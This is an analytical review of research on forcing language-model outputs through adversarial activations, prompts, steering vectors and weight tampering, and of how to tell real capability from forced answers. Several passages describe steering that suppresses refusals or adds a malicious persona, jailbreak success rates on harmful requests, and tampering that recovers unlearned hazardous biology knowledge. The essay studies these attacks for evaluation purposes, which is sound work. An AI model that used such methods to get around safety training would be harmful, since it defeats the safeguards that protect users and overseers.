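The score is the share of target tokens that the model ranks first. It is close to one for short targets and falls toward zero as they get longer. Fort fits an S-shaped curve to the scores and uses it to find t_max, the target length at which the score is 50%. He calls this threshold arbitrary.

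The whole study is in effect a random-target control. No model has learned that one particular string of 100 random tokens follows another, so a successful intervention can't reflect knowledge of the target.

One of Fort's demonstrations uses real words and could easily mislead. The input is "A simple math problem: 1 + 2 =". Changing 25 of the 1,024 numbers in the vector for "A" makes the model continue with "turtle", and changing all 1,024 makes it recite 40 tokens of a war poem. The model may have memorized the poem, but the recitation is weak evidence that it did, because t_max for a single altered vector is about 65 random tokens in Pythia-410M, whose vectors also have 1,024 numbers.

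### Deriving the law

Fort's formula comes from counting bits on both sides of the model. It uses these quantities:

- d is the number of values in each activation, and p is the number of bits that store each value.
- a is the number of token positions the attacker alters, and f is the fraction of the values at each position that the attacker may change.
- n is the number of contexts that one perturbation must serve, each with its own target.
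- V is the size of the vocabulary.
- χ, the attack resistance, is the number of bits the attacker must control to determine one bit of output.

The attacker controls f·a·d·p bits. Determining t tokens in each of n contexts takes n·t·log2(V) bits of output. At the longest possible target, the first number equals χ times the second:

f·a·d·p = χ · n · t_max · log2(V)

Solving for t_max gives

t_max = κ·f·a / n, where κ = d·p / (χ·log2(V))

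The attack multiplier κ is the number of output tokens that one fully controlled position can dictate in one context. Fort measures κ by running attacks and then calculates the resistance from it:

χ = d·p / (κ·log2(V))

Pythia-1.4B has activations of 2,048 values at 16 bits each, so an attacker who alters one position controls 32,768 bits. Specifying one token from the model's vocabulary of 50,304 takes about 15.6 bits. The measured κ, the number of output tokens controlled per altered position, is about 128.4, or about 2,005 bits of output. So χ, the number of input bits needed to control each output bit, is 32,768 / 2,005, or about 16. If every bit of input controlled a bit of output, χ would be 1. Fort suspects that models don't use all 16 bits of each value.

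The length, t_max, grows roughly in proportion to a, the number of altered positions. With one, two, four and eight altered positions, t_max was 124, 262, 511 and 910 tokens, while the law with κ = 128.4 predicts 128, 257, 514 and 1,027. Changing a random fraction of the values had about the same effect as changing proportionally fewer positions.

The value of χ depends partly on choices Fort made. At t_max only half of the target tokens are right, and counting just those would double χ to about 33. But his searches were short, and a better search would lower χ without any change in the model. Kuratov and colleagues ran up to 5,000 steps on Pythia-1.4B and fitted 139 tokens of random words with 99% accuracy, although random words are a little more predictable than random tokens.

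Fort repeated the measurement on eight models, including these seven:

| Model | Values per activation (d) | κ | χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |

He emphasizes that χ varies little within the Pythia family, staying between about 15 and 25 while the number of weights grows fortyfold. He takes this as support for a geometric explanation of adversarial attacks, that they succeed because the attacker controls far more dimensions than the output has. An image classifier, for example, may take in 150,528 values and choose among 1,000 classes, a choice that carries only about 10 bits. With a language model, the experimenter can lengthen the output until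 the attack fails.

The other models fit the linear law less well. Phi-1 and Pythia-1.4B have activations of the same size and almost the same vocabulary, yet one altered vector can force three times as many tokens in Pythia. In Phi-1, t_max also grew faster than the law predicts, from 32 to 77 to 205 as the number of altered positions went from one to two to four, so a single κ describes it poorly. Anyone estimating how much output an intervention could force in a new model should measure it there instead of assuming a χ of about 20.

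An altered activation vector can control output tokens far from its own position. In Pythia-70M, the vector was just as effective with 100 random tokens between it and the target as with none. Its effect declined slowly at longer distances, and at 2,000 tokens it could still control about eight target tokens.

### One perturbation for several contexts

Fort also required one perturbation to work in several contexts at once. It had to make the first context continue with one random target, the second with another, and so on. The search added up the gradients from all n pairs before each step. The results for Pythia-1.4B, with one altered position, were:

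| Contexts sharing the perturbation | Predicted t_max | Measured t_max | Tokens dictated in all contexts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 124 | 124 |
| 2 | 64 | 71 | 141 |
| 4 | 32 | 34 | 136 |
| 8 | 16 | 17 | 134 |

The last column, which multiplies n by the measured length, hardly changes. One perturbation can force a roughly fixed total number of tokens, which is split across the contexts that share it. Eight separate searches, one per context, would force about 990 tokens in total, compared with 134 for the shared perturbation. The difference between per-example and shared interventions in the linear example therefore also appears in a real model.

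The budget also gives a rough idea of how many inputs a shared intervention must work on before its success is evidence of more than stored answers. One altered vector in Pythia-1.4B can determine about 2,005 bits of output. The answer to a four-option question takes 2 bits, so one vector could store the answers to about 1,000 such questions if the law holds far beyond the eight contexts Fort tried. If a researcher fits a shared vector to 100 questions and the model then answers them all correctly, the fitting may have simply stored those answers in the vector. The researcher would have to test it on new questions to find out.

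A perturbation that works across many contexts is evidence of a latent capability only if the outputs vary correctly with the input. The n targets count separately in the law because Fort drew each one independently. But a perturbation that makes the model print "turtle" after every context has to specify only one token, however many contexts there are.

### The price of control through real tokens

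Most users can choose a model's input tokens but can't alter its activations, so Fort also ran a version of the attack on Pythia-70M that replaces tokens in a random 40-token context. Starting at the first position, the search tries every token in the vocabulary and keeps the best one before moving to the next position. Forcing one chosen output token took about 12 replacements, two took 17 and four took 33. On average, he needed about eight input tokens for each output token, whereas altering one activation vector in the same model forced 24 output tokens. Fewer input tokens may be enough, because a search that settles one position at a time can miss better combinations.

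Nearly all of this difference comes from the amount of information the attacker controls. Choosing a token takes 15.6 bits, while a vector of 512 values at 16 bits each holds 8,192 bits. Per bit, tokens are more effective than activations, with a lower resistance (8.3 compared with 21.7). Fort finds this reasonable because training teaches a model to respond to tokens and never exposes it to arbitrary vectors.

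*What's the Magic Word?* measured the same kind of control in larger models. It defines a model as k-ε controllable on a set of examples if prompts of at most k tokens fail to reach no more than a share ε of the targets. The definition ignores the trivial case in which the prompt's author simply writes the output in the model's place. The searches put up to ten tokens in front of passages from Wikipedia and tried to make a chosen token the most likely one to come next. On Falcon-7b, an open model with 7 billion weights, the results depended heavily on the target:

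| Target token | Share reached with at most ten prompt tokens |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next | 97% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely tokens | 89% |
| A token drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking | 46% |

The last figure is close to that of Fort, who needed about 12 tokens to succeed half the time in a model a hundredth of the size. In both experiments, forcing an arbitrary target took roughly ten input tokens per output token.

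Short prompts are more informative than altered activations because a search restricted to ten real tokens often fails on arbitrary targets. Its success rate drops from 97% to 46% on those targets, so success depends on what the model already favors. Some of the 97% is unsurprising, because the model would have ranked many of those tokens first without the added prompt. But the model's ranking doesn't explain everything, because among the arbitrary targets that the search reached, unlikely tokens needed prompts about as long as likely ones did.

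A failed search doesn't prove that an output is unreachable, since a better search might find a prompt that produces it. For a single attention layer, however, *What's the Magic Word?* proves that some outputs can't be reached by any prompt of a given length. The given text's contribution to the layer's output may have a component that points away from the desired output. A prompt of k tokens can cancel at most k·γ of that component, where γ depends on the text, the layer's weights and the largest input vectors allowed. If the component is larger than k·γ, no prompt of k tokens can produce the desired output. The proof uses only the size of the prompt's vectors, so it also covers optimized vectors that match no token, but the bound loosens if the search is allowed to use larger vectors.

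For whole models, researchers estimate reachable sets by sampling. *GenCtrl* (2026) presents an algorithm that does this with probabilistic guarantees. *Controllable AI* (2026) distinguishes outputs that are reachable from one fixed context from those reachable from at least a fraction 1 − λ of all contexts. The second condition is stricter, but it still allows a different prompt for each context, so it does not require a shared intervention. In one of the paper's examples, a user tried to control the formality of Gemma3-4B's text by giving corrections over five turns, but most of the formality range remained unreachable.

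### States that no text produces

An altered activation may be one that no prompt could produce. Prompts are made of discrete tokens, and each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and position, so prompts can reach only isolated points in a continuous space. An altered activation can lie anywhere in that space.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under assumptions that fit ordinary training, adding a steering vector almost surely moves the model into a state that no prompt produces (hence "non-surjective"). The result holds for random vectors and for the usual steering vectors, which are computed as a difference of averages. Someone could choose a vector so that the steered activation matches a prompt's at one position, but the two would almost surely differ at the next.

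They tested this on three small chat models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, with ten prompts for each of two kinds of steering. One kind suppressed the model's refusals and the other gave it a malicious persona. They used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but with steered activations it found no match for the first token in any model or for any prompt. When they took the nearest token at each position instead, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it as it normally would.

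The theorem concerns exact equality, so a prompt that produced an activation extremely close to the steered one would still count as a failure. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches for later work, although the distances they measured were not small. Their proof also treats activations as real numbers, whereas a computer stores them with limited precision. By the counting bound for the small Llama model, prompts of more than about 1,931 tokens outnumber the values that one activation can take, so counting alone can't rule out a match at one position for prompts that long. However, they found the same pattern in a version of the model with 4-bit weights.

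Even when no prompt can produce a steered activation, some prompt may still produce the same behavior. The final steps of a model turn a vector of thousands of numbers into a choice of one token, so many different activations give the same text. In one experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the Llama model was instructed to copy out a steered response and did so word for word, with activations unlike the steered ones. In another, as they added more examples to a prompt, up to 64, the model began to comply with requests it had refused, while its activations moved further from the steered ones. They sometimes write that no real prompt exhibits steered behavior, but their theorem supports this only for internal states, not for the text a user sees.

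### Steering compared with attacks through text

Whether steering reveals a weakness that users could exploit is therefore a question for experiment. Researchers call access to a model's activations or weights white-box access, and access only through text black-box access. Mishra and colleagues compared a steering attack with one simple attack through text, using 572 harmful requests and seven models. Four of the models gave these results:

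| Model | No attack | Attack through text | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 55.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

Each entry is the share of requests that the model didn't refuse. Mishra and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so the shares may include evasive or useless replies. This would help explain why they are high even without an attack.

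The bottom row supports Mishra and colleagues' main conclusion. Latent adversarial training teaches a model to behave well while its activations are disturbed. The model trained this way resisted the text attack completely, but steering still worked on it, so success with steering doesn't imply that a matching prompt exists. However, the row covers only one model and one simple attack, and a more elaborate prompt might have worked. In the other three rows, the steering result would have been a fair warning about text attacks, because text alone did nearly as well on two models and raised the rate considerably on the third. Mishra and colleagues recommend that evaluations report white-box and black-box results separately.

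Interventions also differ in how closely they resemble the effect of a prompt. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) had models answer under an instruction, such as one to flatter the user. They then ran the same answers through the same models without the instruction and measured the instruction's effect as the difference in activations. The effect was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, while common steering methods add the same vector with the same strength at every token.

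They then trained a rule to imitate the instruction. It changes an activation A to

A + α·λ(A)·z

where z is a fixed direction, α sets the overall strength and λ(A) is a number that a small trained function computes from the activation itself. Across three benchmarks this amortized method worked better than existing steering methods, and on two of them it compared well with prompting.

Heyman and Vandeputte trained the rule in two ways, either to reproduce the activations that the instruction causes or only to make the instructed answer likely. The second worked better for some attributes because it could depart from what the prompt does. A search that optimizes only the output, as Fort's does, isn't constrained to stay near the activations that text produces.

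Heyman and Vandeputte cite work by Bigelow and colleagues that treats prompting and constant steering as two ways of shifting a model's belief in the same concept. Mishra and colleagues call this a useful abstraction but deny that prompting and steering are the same inside the model. The two positions are compatible if the equivalence applies only to outputs.

### Where access to activations matters

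Altered activations are a practical threat in some systems, and Fort gives two examples. Some retrieval systems store documents as vectors and insert them directly among the model's activations, so whoever controls the document store can alter the activations without using tokens. Many models that accept images also convert each image into vectors and place them among the text vectors. An attacker who supplies only the image has less freedom than Fort's search, because the image-processing network must be able to produce the vectors, but pixels still allow much finer adjustments than words do. Anyone can also alter the activations of a model whose weights are public.

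Evaluators may also want to use such attacks on models that users can reach only through text. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out that testing with prompts can only put a lower bound on a model's worst behavior, since nobody can try every prompt. They compare their approach to designing buildings for loads several times greater than expected. If a model withstands attacks on its activations and weights, evaluators have more reason to think it will withstand prompts nobody has tried.

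They tested this on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B trained to unlearn hazardous biology, using five prompt attacks and six that altered activations or weights. Altering activations tended to recover more correct answers on the models where prompts also recovered more. Attacks that retrained the weights were stronger. The better of two such attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and on 60 of them when the prompt attacks came from the UK AI Security Institute, which had kept its methods secret from the rest of the team.

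Che and colleagues knew of Fort's result and guarded against it by fitting each attack to work on any prompt, so that success would reflect a recovered capability and not an answer forced on the model. Sharing an attack across their 64 fitting questions would not be enough by itself, because the answers to 64 four-option questions take 128 bits, and at a resistance of 25 a single activation in Llama-3-8B could determine about 2,600 bits. The precaution works because they tested the attacks on different questions, so an attack that only encoded the answers to those 64 would not have helped.

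Tampering estimates the worst case but doesn't guarantee an upper bound on it. On the Llama model before unlearning, the best prompt attack reached 75% on the biology questions, while the best tampering attack reached only 71%. The estimate can also be far too pessimistic. This would be true for the Llama model with latent adversarial training if the one text attack Mishra and colleagues tried was typical of what users could do.

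## Hidden states optimized on one reasoning problem

Che and colleagues guarded against stored answers by testing their attacks on new questions. Another safeguard is to run the search without using the answer. A search on one math problem can look for hidden states (activations) that lead the model to a better solution, guided only by a judgment of what the model has written so far. The value of a success as evidence then depends on the source of that judgment.

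### How LatentSeek revises a solution

*Seek in the Dark* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method of this kind called LatentSeek. The model first writes an ordinary step-by-step solution (a chain of thought). LatentSeek keeps the final-layer vectors for the start of that solution, such as the first 20% of its tokens, and treats them as adjustable parameters. It converts these vectors into tokens with the output head, has the model write the rest, scores the whole text and adjusts the vectors. It repeats this until the score passes a threshold or it reaches the update limit, typically ten.

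The score R lies between −1 and 0. Because the text consists of discrete tokens, the search can't follow a gradient from the score back to the vectors. It uses policy gradient instead, a technique from reinforcement learning that changes the probability of what the model just wrote according to its score:

z_t ← z_t + η · R · ∇ log p(x_t | z_t)

Here z_t is the vector at position t, x_t is the token it produced and η is the step size. Since R is never positive, an update can only make the current tokens less likely, and a worse score lowers their probability more. The gradient is close to zero wherever the model was nearly certain of its token, so the search mostly replaces tokens the model was unsure about.

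The adjusted vectors influence the rest of the solution only through the tokens they produce. Anyone could type the same opening and have the model continue from it, which is not true of the steered activations that Mishra and colleagues studied. The openings can be garbled. One solution starts "Let find this, let'll more understand it down step two" and still reaches the correct distance of 230 miles. Li and colleagues infer that a model's best reasoning path need not resemble a human one. A simpler explanation is that the update treats each position separately, which tends to break up sentences, and that the model can recover because the problem is still in its context.

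### What each signal tells the search

The known answer, a checker that marks answers right or wrong, or the model's own score can guide such a search. These signals differ in how much outside information about the answer they supply.

A search that has the known answer can receive all the information in it, as in the searches given a full target text. A checker supplies much less. Suppose the search makes at most k tries and stops at the first success. Either the first success comes on one of the k tries or every try fails, so there are k + 1 possible outcomes. The checker therefore supplies at most log2(k + 1) bits, however the search uses its failures. The model's own score supplies no outside information, because the same frozen model computes it from the problem and the attempted solution.

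The AIME, an American mathematics competition, is a convenient example because every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, so an answer takes log2(1000) ≈ 9.97 bits to specify.

| Signal | What someone must supply | Most it can tell 256 tries about an AIME answer |
|---|---|---|
| Known answer | The answer | 9.97 bits |
| Right-or-wrong checker | A verdict on each try | 8.01 bits |
| Model's own score | Nothing | 0 bits |

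When the model's own score guides the search, a success is good evidence that the model and the search procedure together can solve the problem. Some information can still leak in if researchers choose settings after looking at test results, but this amounts to a few bits across the whole benchmark.

Li and colleagues tested both the model's own score and a perfect checker, which compares the final answer with the answer key. They obtained the model's own score by prompting it to judge its solution, and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this judgment was right about 83% of the time. The results below are averages over five models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights and two answer formats:

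| Benchmark | Chain of thought | LatentSeek, own score | LatentSeek, perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.5% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| MATH-500 | 53.3% | 57.8% | 75.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 13.0% |

The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the gain from the model's own score there is about two problems per model.

The perfect checker gives every wrong answer the same score of −1, so the score contains no information about what went wrong. Li and colleagues also ran a control that gave −1 at every step, whether the answer was right or wrong. On GSM8K with one of the answer formats, the control averaged 63.0%, barely above the 61.6% for an ordinary chain of thought. With the same settings, the control and the perfect checker make identical updates until the first correct answer. Most of the checker's benefit must therefore come from stopping the search once it reaches a correct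 answer.

### Guessing an AIME answer

A checker that only says when to stop can make blind guessing look like skill. A uniform guess at an AIME answer is right once in 1,000 times, so the chance that at least one of 256 independent guesses is right is

1 − 0.999^256 ≈ 22.6%

On a 30-problem exam, a program that prints random integers would solve 6.8 problems on average.

Li and colleagues ran LatentSeek on Qwen2.5-1.5B, their smallest model, with the perfect checker and up to 256 updates. It solved seven AIME 2024 problems (23.3%). They compare this with 9.3% for GPT-4o, a much larger model that had one attempt and no checker, and conclude that even a small model's latent space is highly expressive. The score doesn't support that conclusion, because random guessing would do about as well.

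The number of updates gives some evidence that the model did more than guess. The average over all 30 problems was 211.8. If the 23 unsolved problems used all 256 updates, the seven solved ones took about 67 on average, while successful random guesses would take about 123. Some of the seven may therefore reflect real ability, but seven cases are too few to be sure. The same setup reached 82.8% on MATH-500 after an average of 61.8 updates. This is better evidence because many MATH-500 answers are fractions or expressions rather than integers in a known range.

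Guessing doesn't work for a long proof. Suppose a random text generator has a 2^−500 chance of writing a valid proof of a theorem. Checking 256 texts raises the chance of finding a proof at most 256-fold, to 2^−492. If a search finds a proof in 256 tries, the model must have supplied nearly all of it. A proof checker also needs no answer key, so researchers can use it on unsolved problems.

### Plain sampling with the same number of tries

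The obvious baseline is to draw many solutions from the unmodified model and apply the same checker. Li and colleagues instead compare their 256-update result with published figures for 256 samples from the same model (20.0% on AIME 2024 and 81.8% on MATH-500). A learned scorer picked the answer from those samples, whereas LatentSeek used a perfect checker to identify correct answers, so the comparison can't show that searching hidden states beats sampling.

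When both methods relied on the model's own score, LatentSeek did better than best-of-N, which samples N solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. The lead depended heavily on the answer format. On GSM8K, it was 15.2 points, the paper's headline figure, when the model was prompted to answer in JSON, but 2.8 points when it was prompted to give a boxed answer.

A later paper from an overlapping team casts more doubt on the gains. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GradCuit*, ran LatentSeek again on some of the same models. These are the GSM8K scores before and after the search:

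| Model and format | Li and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, boxed | 50.2 → 78.5 | 81.7 → 82.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JSON | 69.1 → 83.7 | 76.6 → 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, JSON | 66.4 → 85.1 | 79.9 → 79.1 |

The final scores differ much less than the starting ones. Much of the original gain seems to have come from repairing a poor first attempt, which a better prompt could also do. In the newer experiments, self-consistency, which samples several solutions and takes the most common answer, beat LatentSeek in four of six averages across benchmarks and formats. *Thinking on the Fly* (Ye, Liang and Shan, 2025) also reports weaker results for LatentSeek on AIME 2024. With Llama-3.1-8B, LatentSeek solved one problem under each prompt, compared with three and two in the original paper.

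Yu and colleagues' own method inserts adjustable vectors at a middle layer, where they can directly affect every later token. The vectors start as the activations for a fixed sentence that asks the model to think step by step. With boxed answers, average accuracy was 60.5% for an ordinary chain of thought, 62.0% with the sentence alone, 64.2% when the vectors moved in random directions, and 66.6% when they followed the policy gradient. The gradient's direction therefore accounts for 2.4 of the 6.1 points gained, and the rest comes from the added sentence and from trying different states.

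Ye and colleagues use another internal signal, the model's confidence. They put adjustable vectors after the problem and search for values that make the model's next-token predictions more sharply peaked, without generating any text during the search. Llama-3.1-8B's average on five math benchmarks rose from 42.4% to 48.7%, but adding placeholder tokens without optimizing them gave 45.9%. They acknowledge that confidence is an imperfect proxy for correctness.

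*GTS* (2026) amortizes this optimization by training a small sampler to propose changes to a frozen model's latent states, using rewards from its training problems. *LatentWeave* (2026) combines amortization with search on problems that involve both images and text. For each new problem, a network trained on the results of earlier searches writes a guiding text, and a new search then refines the frozen model's hidden states.

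### Whether rare successes show ability

Repeated sampling can serve as an existence proof without any intervention. If one of 1,024 samples is correct, could the model already solve the problem? The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning that rewards automatically verified answers. The trained models did better with one try, but their base models did better with tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning paths were already present in the base models and that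 training only made them more frequent.

On the AIME, guessing could produce part of this pattern. Uniform guesses would solve 12% of the problems at k = 128 and 64% at k = 1,024. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that the base model rarely got right. They found at least one correct chain of thought for five of the six AIME 2024 problems they could judge, and for 24 of 25 on GSM8K. Their best evidence that the crossover isn't just luck is that it also appears in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing every test.

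Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, object that pass@k rewards chance when there are few possible answers. On one set of probability problems with 30 different answers, the base model reached a perfect score after 8,192 tries, but a program guessing uniformly at random among those answers would score 99.98% after 256. They propose measuring the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. On harder variants of five math tasks, the base model solved 14.9% of problems at τ = 0.2 and 1.1% at τ = 0.8, while a version trained with a standard reinforcement learning method solved 22.7% and 12.0%. Their metric measures reliability, which matters to users, but an unreliable model can still have a capability, since a proof can be valid even if it appears only once in a thousand samples.

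*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the existence question more directly by counting a success only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct. A language model graded the reasoning, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand. By this measure, the trained model led its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The lead was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and there was no improvement on Minerva. The experiment covers only one pair of models, but it shows that counting final answers alone can change which model appears to solve more problems.

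None of these comparisons includes a version of the random-target control that would need no new samples. Researchers could score the same samples against the answers to other problems in the benchmark. Any successes would come from chance and from a tendency to write common answers. This control would be more realistic than assuming uniform guesses, because models produce some numbers more often than others.

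Training can also destroy rare successes. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) examines problems that a base model solves in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts. Reinforcement learning typically samples a small group of solutions to each problem and learns from the differences in their rewards. At a 0.2% success rate, a group of eight contains no correct solution 98.4% of the time, so training gets almost no direct signal to preserve the correct approach, and updates on other problems can make it rarer. Zhou found that ordinary training lost problems in this range, and that keeping the model close to its original behavior on them preserved more of the rare successes. This helps explain the crossover, but Zhou counts any answer the verifier accepts, so some of the lost successes may have been lucky.

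*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) continues the dispute, arguing that suitable training can take a model beyond what its base model can do. The evidence so far supports a narrower claim than Yue and colleagues make. Base models can produce valid solutions to some problems they usually fail, but pass@k on short answers overstates the number of such problems.

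### Fitting weights to one puzzle

Test-time training also searches on a single problem, but it has a built-in held-out test. Its best-known use is on ARC, a collection of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. Before answering, the system trains its weights on these pairs, usually along with altered copies such as rotated grids.

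Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) helped popularize the approach in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on that year's competition, calls it a dominant approach among entries based on language models. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) reports that it increased accuracy threefold on the private test puzzles. Scores have since risen far above 2024 levels.

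The search has the outputs of the demonstration pairs, so it could memorize them, and fitting them perfectly would prove little. The score depends only on the test grid, whose solution is not available to the search. Guessing that solution is practically impossible, because a 10-by-10 grid with ten possible colors takes about 332 bits to specify. A correct result is therefore strong evidence that the adapted model captured the rule. It is weaker evidence about the model before adaptation, since the extra training may have added the rule instead of bringing out one the model already had. *ARC Prize 2024* suggests that the training recombines functions already present in the weights, but a correct test grid doesn't show whether it did that or added a new function.

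## Prompts and weight updates trained on many examples

Test-time training on ARC fits a weight update to a few pairs of grids and tests it on one more. Researchers can also fit a single prompt or weight update to hundreds or thousands of examples and test it on others. Memorizing the training answers then helps little, because the test uses different examples. But the training examples also contain information about the task itself, which the prompt or update can encode. Passing a held-out test may therefore depend on knowledge the frozen model never had.

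### Facts as fill-in-the-blank questions

In 2019, Petroni and colleagues introduced LAMA, a benchmark that measures how many facts a language model picks up in training. Each fact links a subject to an object through a relation, such as place of birth. A handwritten template turns the fact into a sentence with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___", and BERT, a model trained to predict missing words, fills the blank with its top prediction. Petroni and colleagues called the score a lower bound on what BERT encodes, since better wording might retrieve more facts.

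Other researchers then looked for better wording automatically, using a second set of facts about the same relations. One method, AutoPrompt, searches for strings of real tokens, which usually read as gibberish. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, dropped the restriction to real tokens. Their method, OptiPrompt, places five or ten free vectors between the subject and the blank, or replaces the words of the handwritten template with free vectors that start from those words' embeddings. For each of 41 relations, gradient descent adjusts the vectors to lower

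L = −(1/N) Σ log P(object | subject, prompt)

over 800 training facts, while BERT stays frozen. None of the training facts appears in LAMA.

The handwritten templates score 31.1%, AutoPrompt 42.2% and OptiPrompt 48.6%. If training a prompt only improves the wording of the question, then BERT encodes nearly half of the facts in LAMA. This conclusion depends on the assumption that facts about some subjects don't help predict facts about others. For example, learning that Dante was born in Florence shouldn't help anyone guess where John Donne was born.

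Zhong and colleagues tested the assumption with two simple classifiers that involve no language model. One always predicts the most common object in the training facts for each relation, and it scores 17.3% on LAMA. The other, a Naive Bayes classifier, also uses how often words in a subject's name occur with each object, and it scores 24.6%. The answers are very unevenly distributed. For example, Antarctica is the answer for 72% of the subjects in the continent relation. On the "member of" relation, Naive Bayes reaches 59.6%, apparently by learning that anything with "football" in its name belongs to FIFA.

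### The same search on a BERT that knows nothing

A classifier can exploit these regularities, but perhaps a handful of vectors in front of a frozen model can't. To find out, Zhong and colleagues ran an untrained-model control. On a slightly reduced version of the benchmark, OptiPrompt scored 50.8% with the trained BERT and 19.9% with a BERT whose weights were all random. The results for single relations, on the full benchmark, differ widely:

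| Relation | Handwritten template | OptiPrompt | OptiPrompt, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 25.4% | 86.3% | 72.3% |
| Religion | 0.6% | 76.5% | 53.7% |
| Genre | 0.8% | 63.6% | 55.3% |
| Country of citizenship | 0.0% | 47.1% | 10.0% |
| Capital | 62.1% | 61.3% | 0.0% |
| Place of birth | 21.1% | 20.6% | 0.3% |

A network that has never been trained on text can get most of the score on continents and genres. But nearly every country or region has its own capital, so there is no common answer to learn, and training the prompt brought no improvement on capitals.

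The gain on citizenship is legitimate. The template leads BERT to answer with adjectives such as "Danish", while LAMA accepts only country names. The trained prompt led BERT to give country names instead, and the score of 10.0% with random weights suggests that most of the countries came from BERT rather than the prompt.

A low score on this control doesn't show that a method's prompts learned nothing from the training examples. AutoPrompt got nothing right with random weights, but on the trained BERT it found prompts that produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time for six relations. With one of these prompts, BERT answered "bishop" for every person in the test. A trained model gives the search more ways to express a regularity, so the control can underestimate how much the prompt learned. Zhong and colleagues therefore ran a second version that randomized only the word embeddings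 and kept BERT's other layers trained. This also randomized the output head, because BERT uses the same weights for its input embeddings and its output. On "member of", OptiPrompt then scored 45.8%, compared with 2.2% when all the weights were random.

Even a prompt that looks like ordinary English can carry information from the training facts. An earlier method, LPAQA, generates paraphrases and keeps the ones that score best. In the prompt for the position a person held, LPAQA added the word "a" before the blank, which raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%, compared with a true share of 27.3%.

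### What survives of the lower bound

Zhong and colleagues next split LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact is easy if at least one of three models fitted to the training facts predicts it, and hard otherwise. The three models are the Naive Bayes classifier, a BERT fine-tuned from random weights, and a BERT fine-tuned from random embeddings.

| Facts | Number | Handwritten | LPAQA | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
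|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10,546 | 41.5% | 47.0% | 68.2% | 75.6% |
| Hard | 23,493 | 24.3% | 25.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| Both | 34,039 | 31.1% | 34.1% | 42.2% | 48.6% |

Averaged over relations, OptiPrompt beats the handwritten templates by 34.1 percentage points on the easy facts and 8.7 on the hard ones. In total, OptiPrompt gets about 7,200 hard facts right, or 21% of the benchmark, and the handwritten templates get about 5,200.

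So 48.6% is not a lower bound on what BERT encodes. The 21% is a much safer lower bound, though Zhong and colleagues warn that some hard facts may be predictable from the training data in ways their three models missed. The 21% also underestimates BERT's knowledge, because BERT can store a fact that is also guessable from the training data. The handwritten templates, which use no training facts, get 41.5% of the easy facts right.

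A correct answer to a handwritten template can also be ambiguous. BERT may have answered that a person was born in Rome only because the name sounds Italian. It learned that association in its own training, so the answer does come from the model, but it isn't knowledge of the person.

Comparisons between models are more reliable than absolute scores. With OptiPrompt, the large version of BERT scored 52.7% and the standard version 50.8%. With random weights, the large version did slightly worse (19.3% compared with 19.9%), so its lead probably doesn't come from a greater ability to exploit the training facts. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that the large version stores another 1% or 2% of the facts.

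### Prompt length as a distance

OptiPrompt keeps the number of vectors fixed and asks how many answers are right. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, turns this around and asks how many vectors a behavior needs. He defines the conditional distance between a model M and a behavior as

C(M, D, T) = the smallest n for which L(M, D, n) ≤ T

where L(M, D, n) is the loss on data D with a trained soft prompt of n vectors, and T is a loss that counts as success. A behavior that one vector brings out is "natural" to the model, in his terms, while one that needs hundreds is distant. Where no threshold suggests itself, he looks for saturation, the point after which more vectors barely lower the loss.

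Nordby trained each prompt on many sequences and measured the loss on others. These are some of his results for Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million weights:

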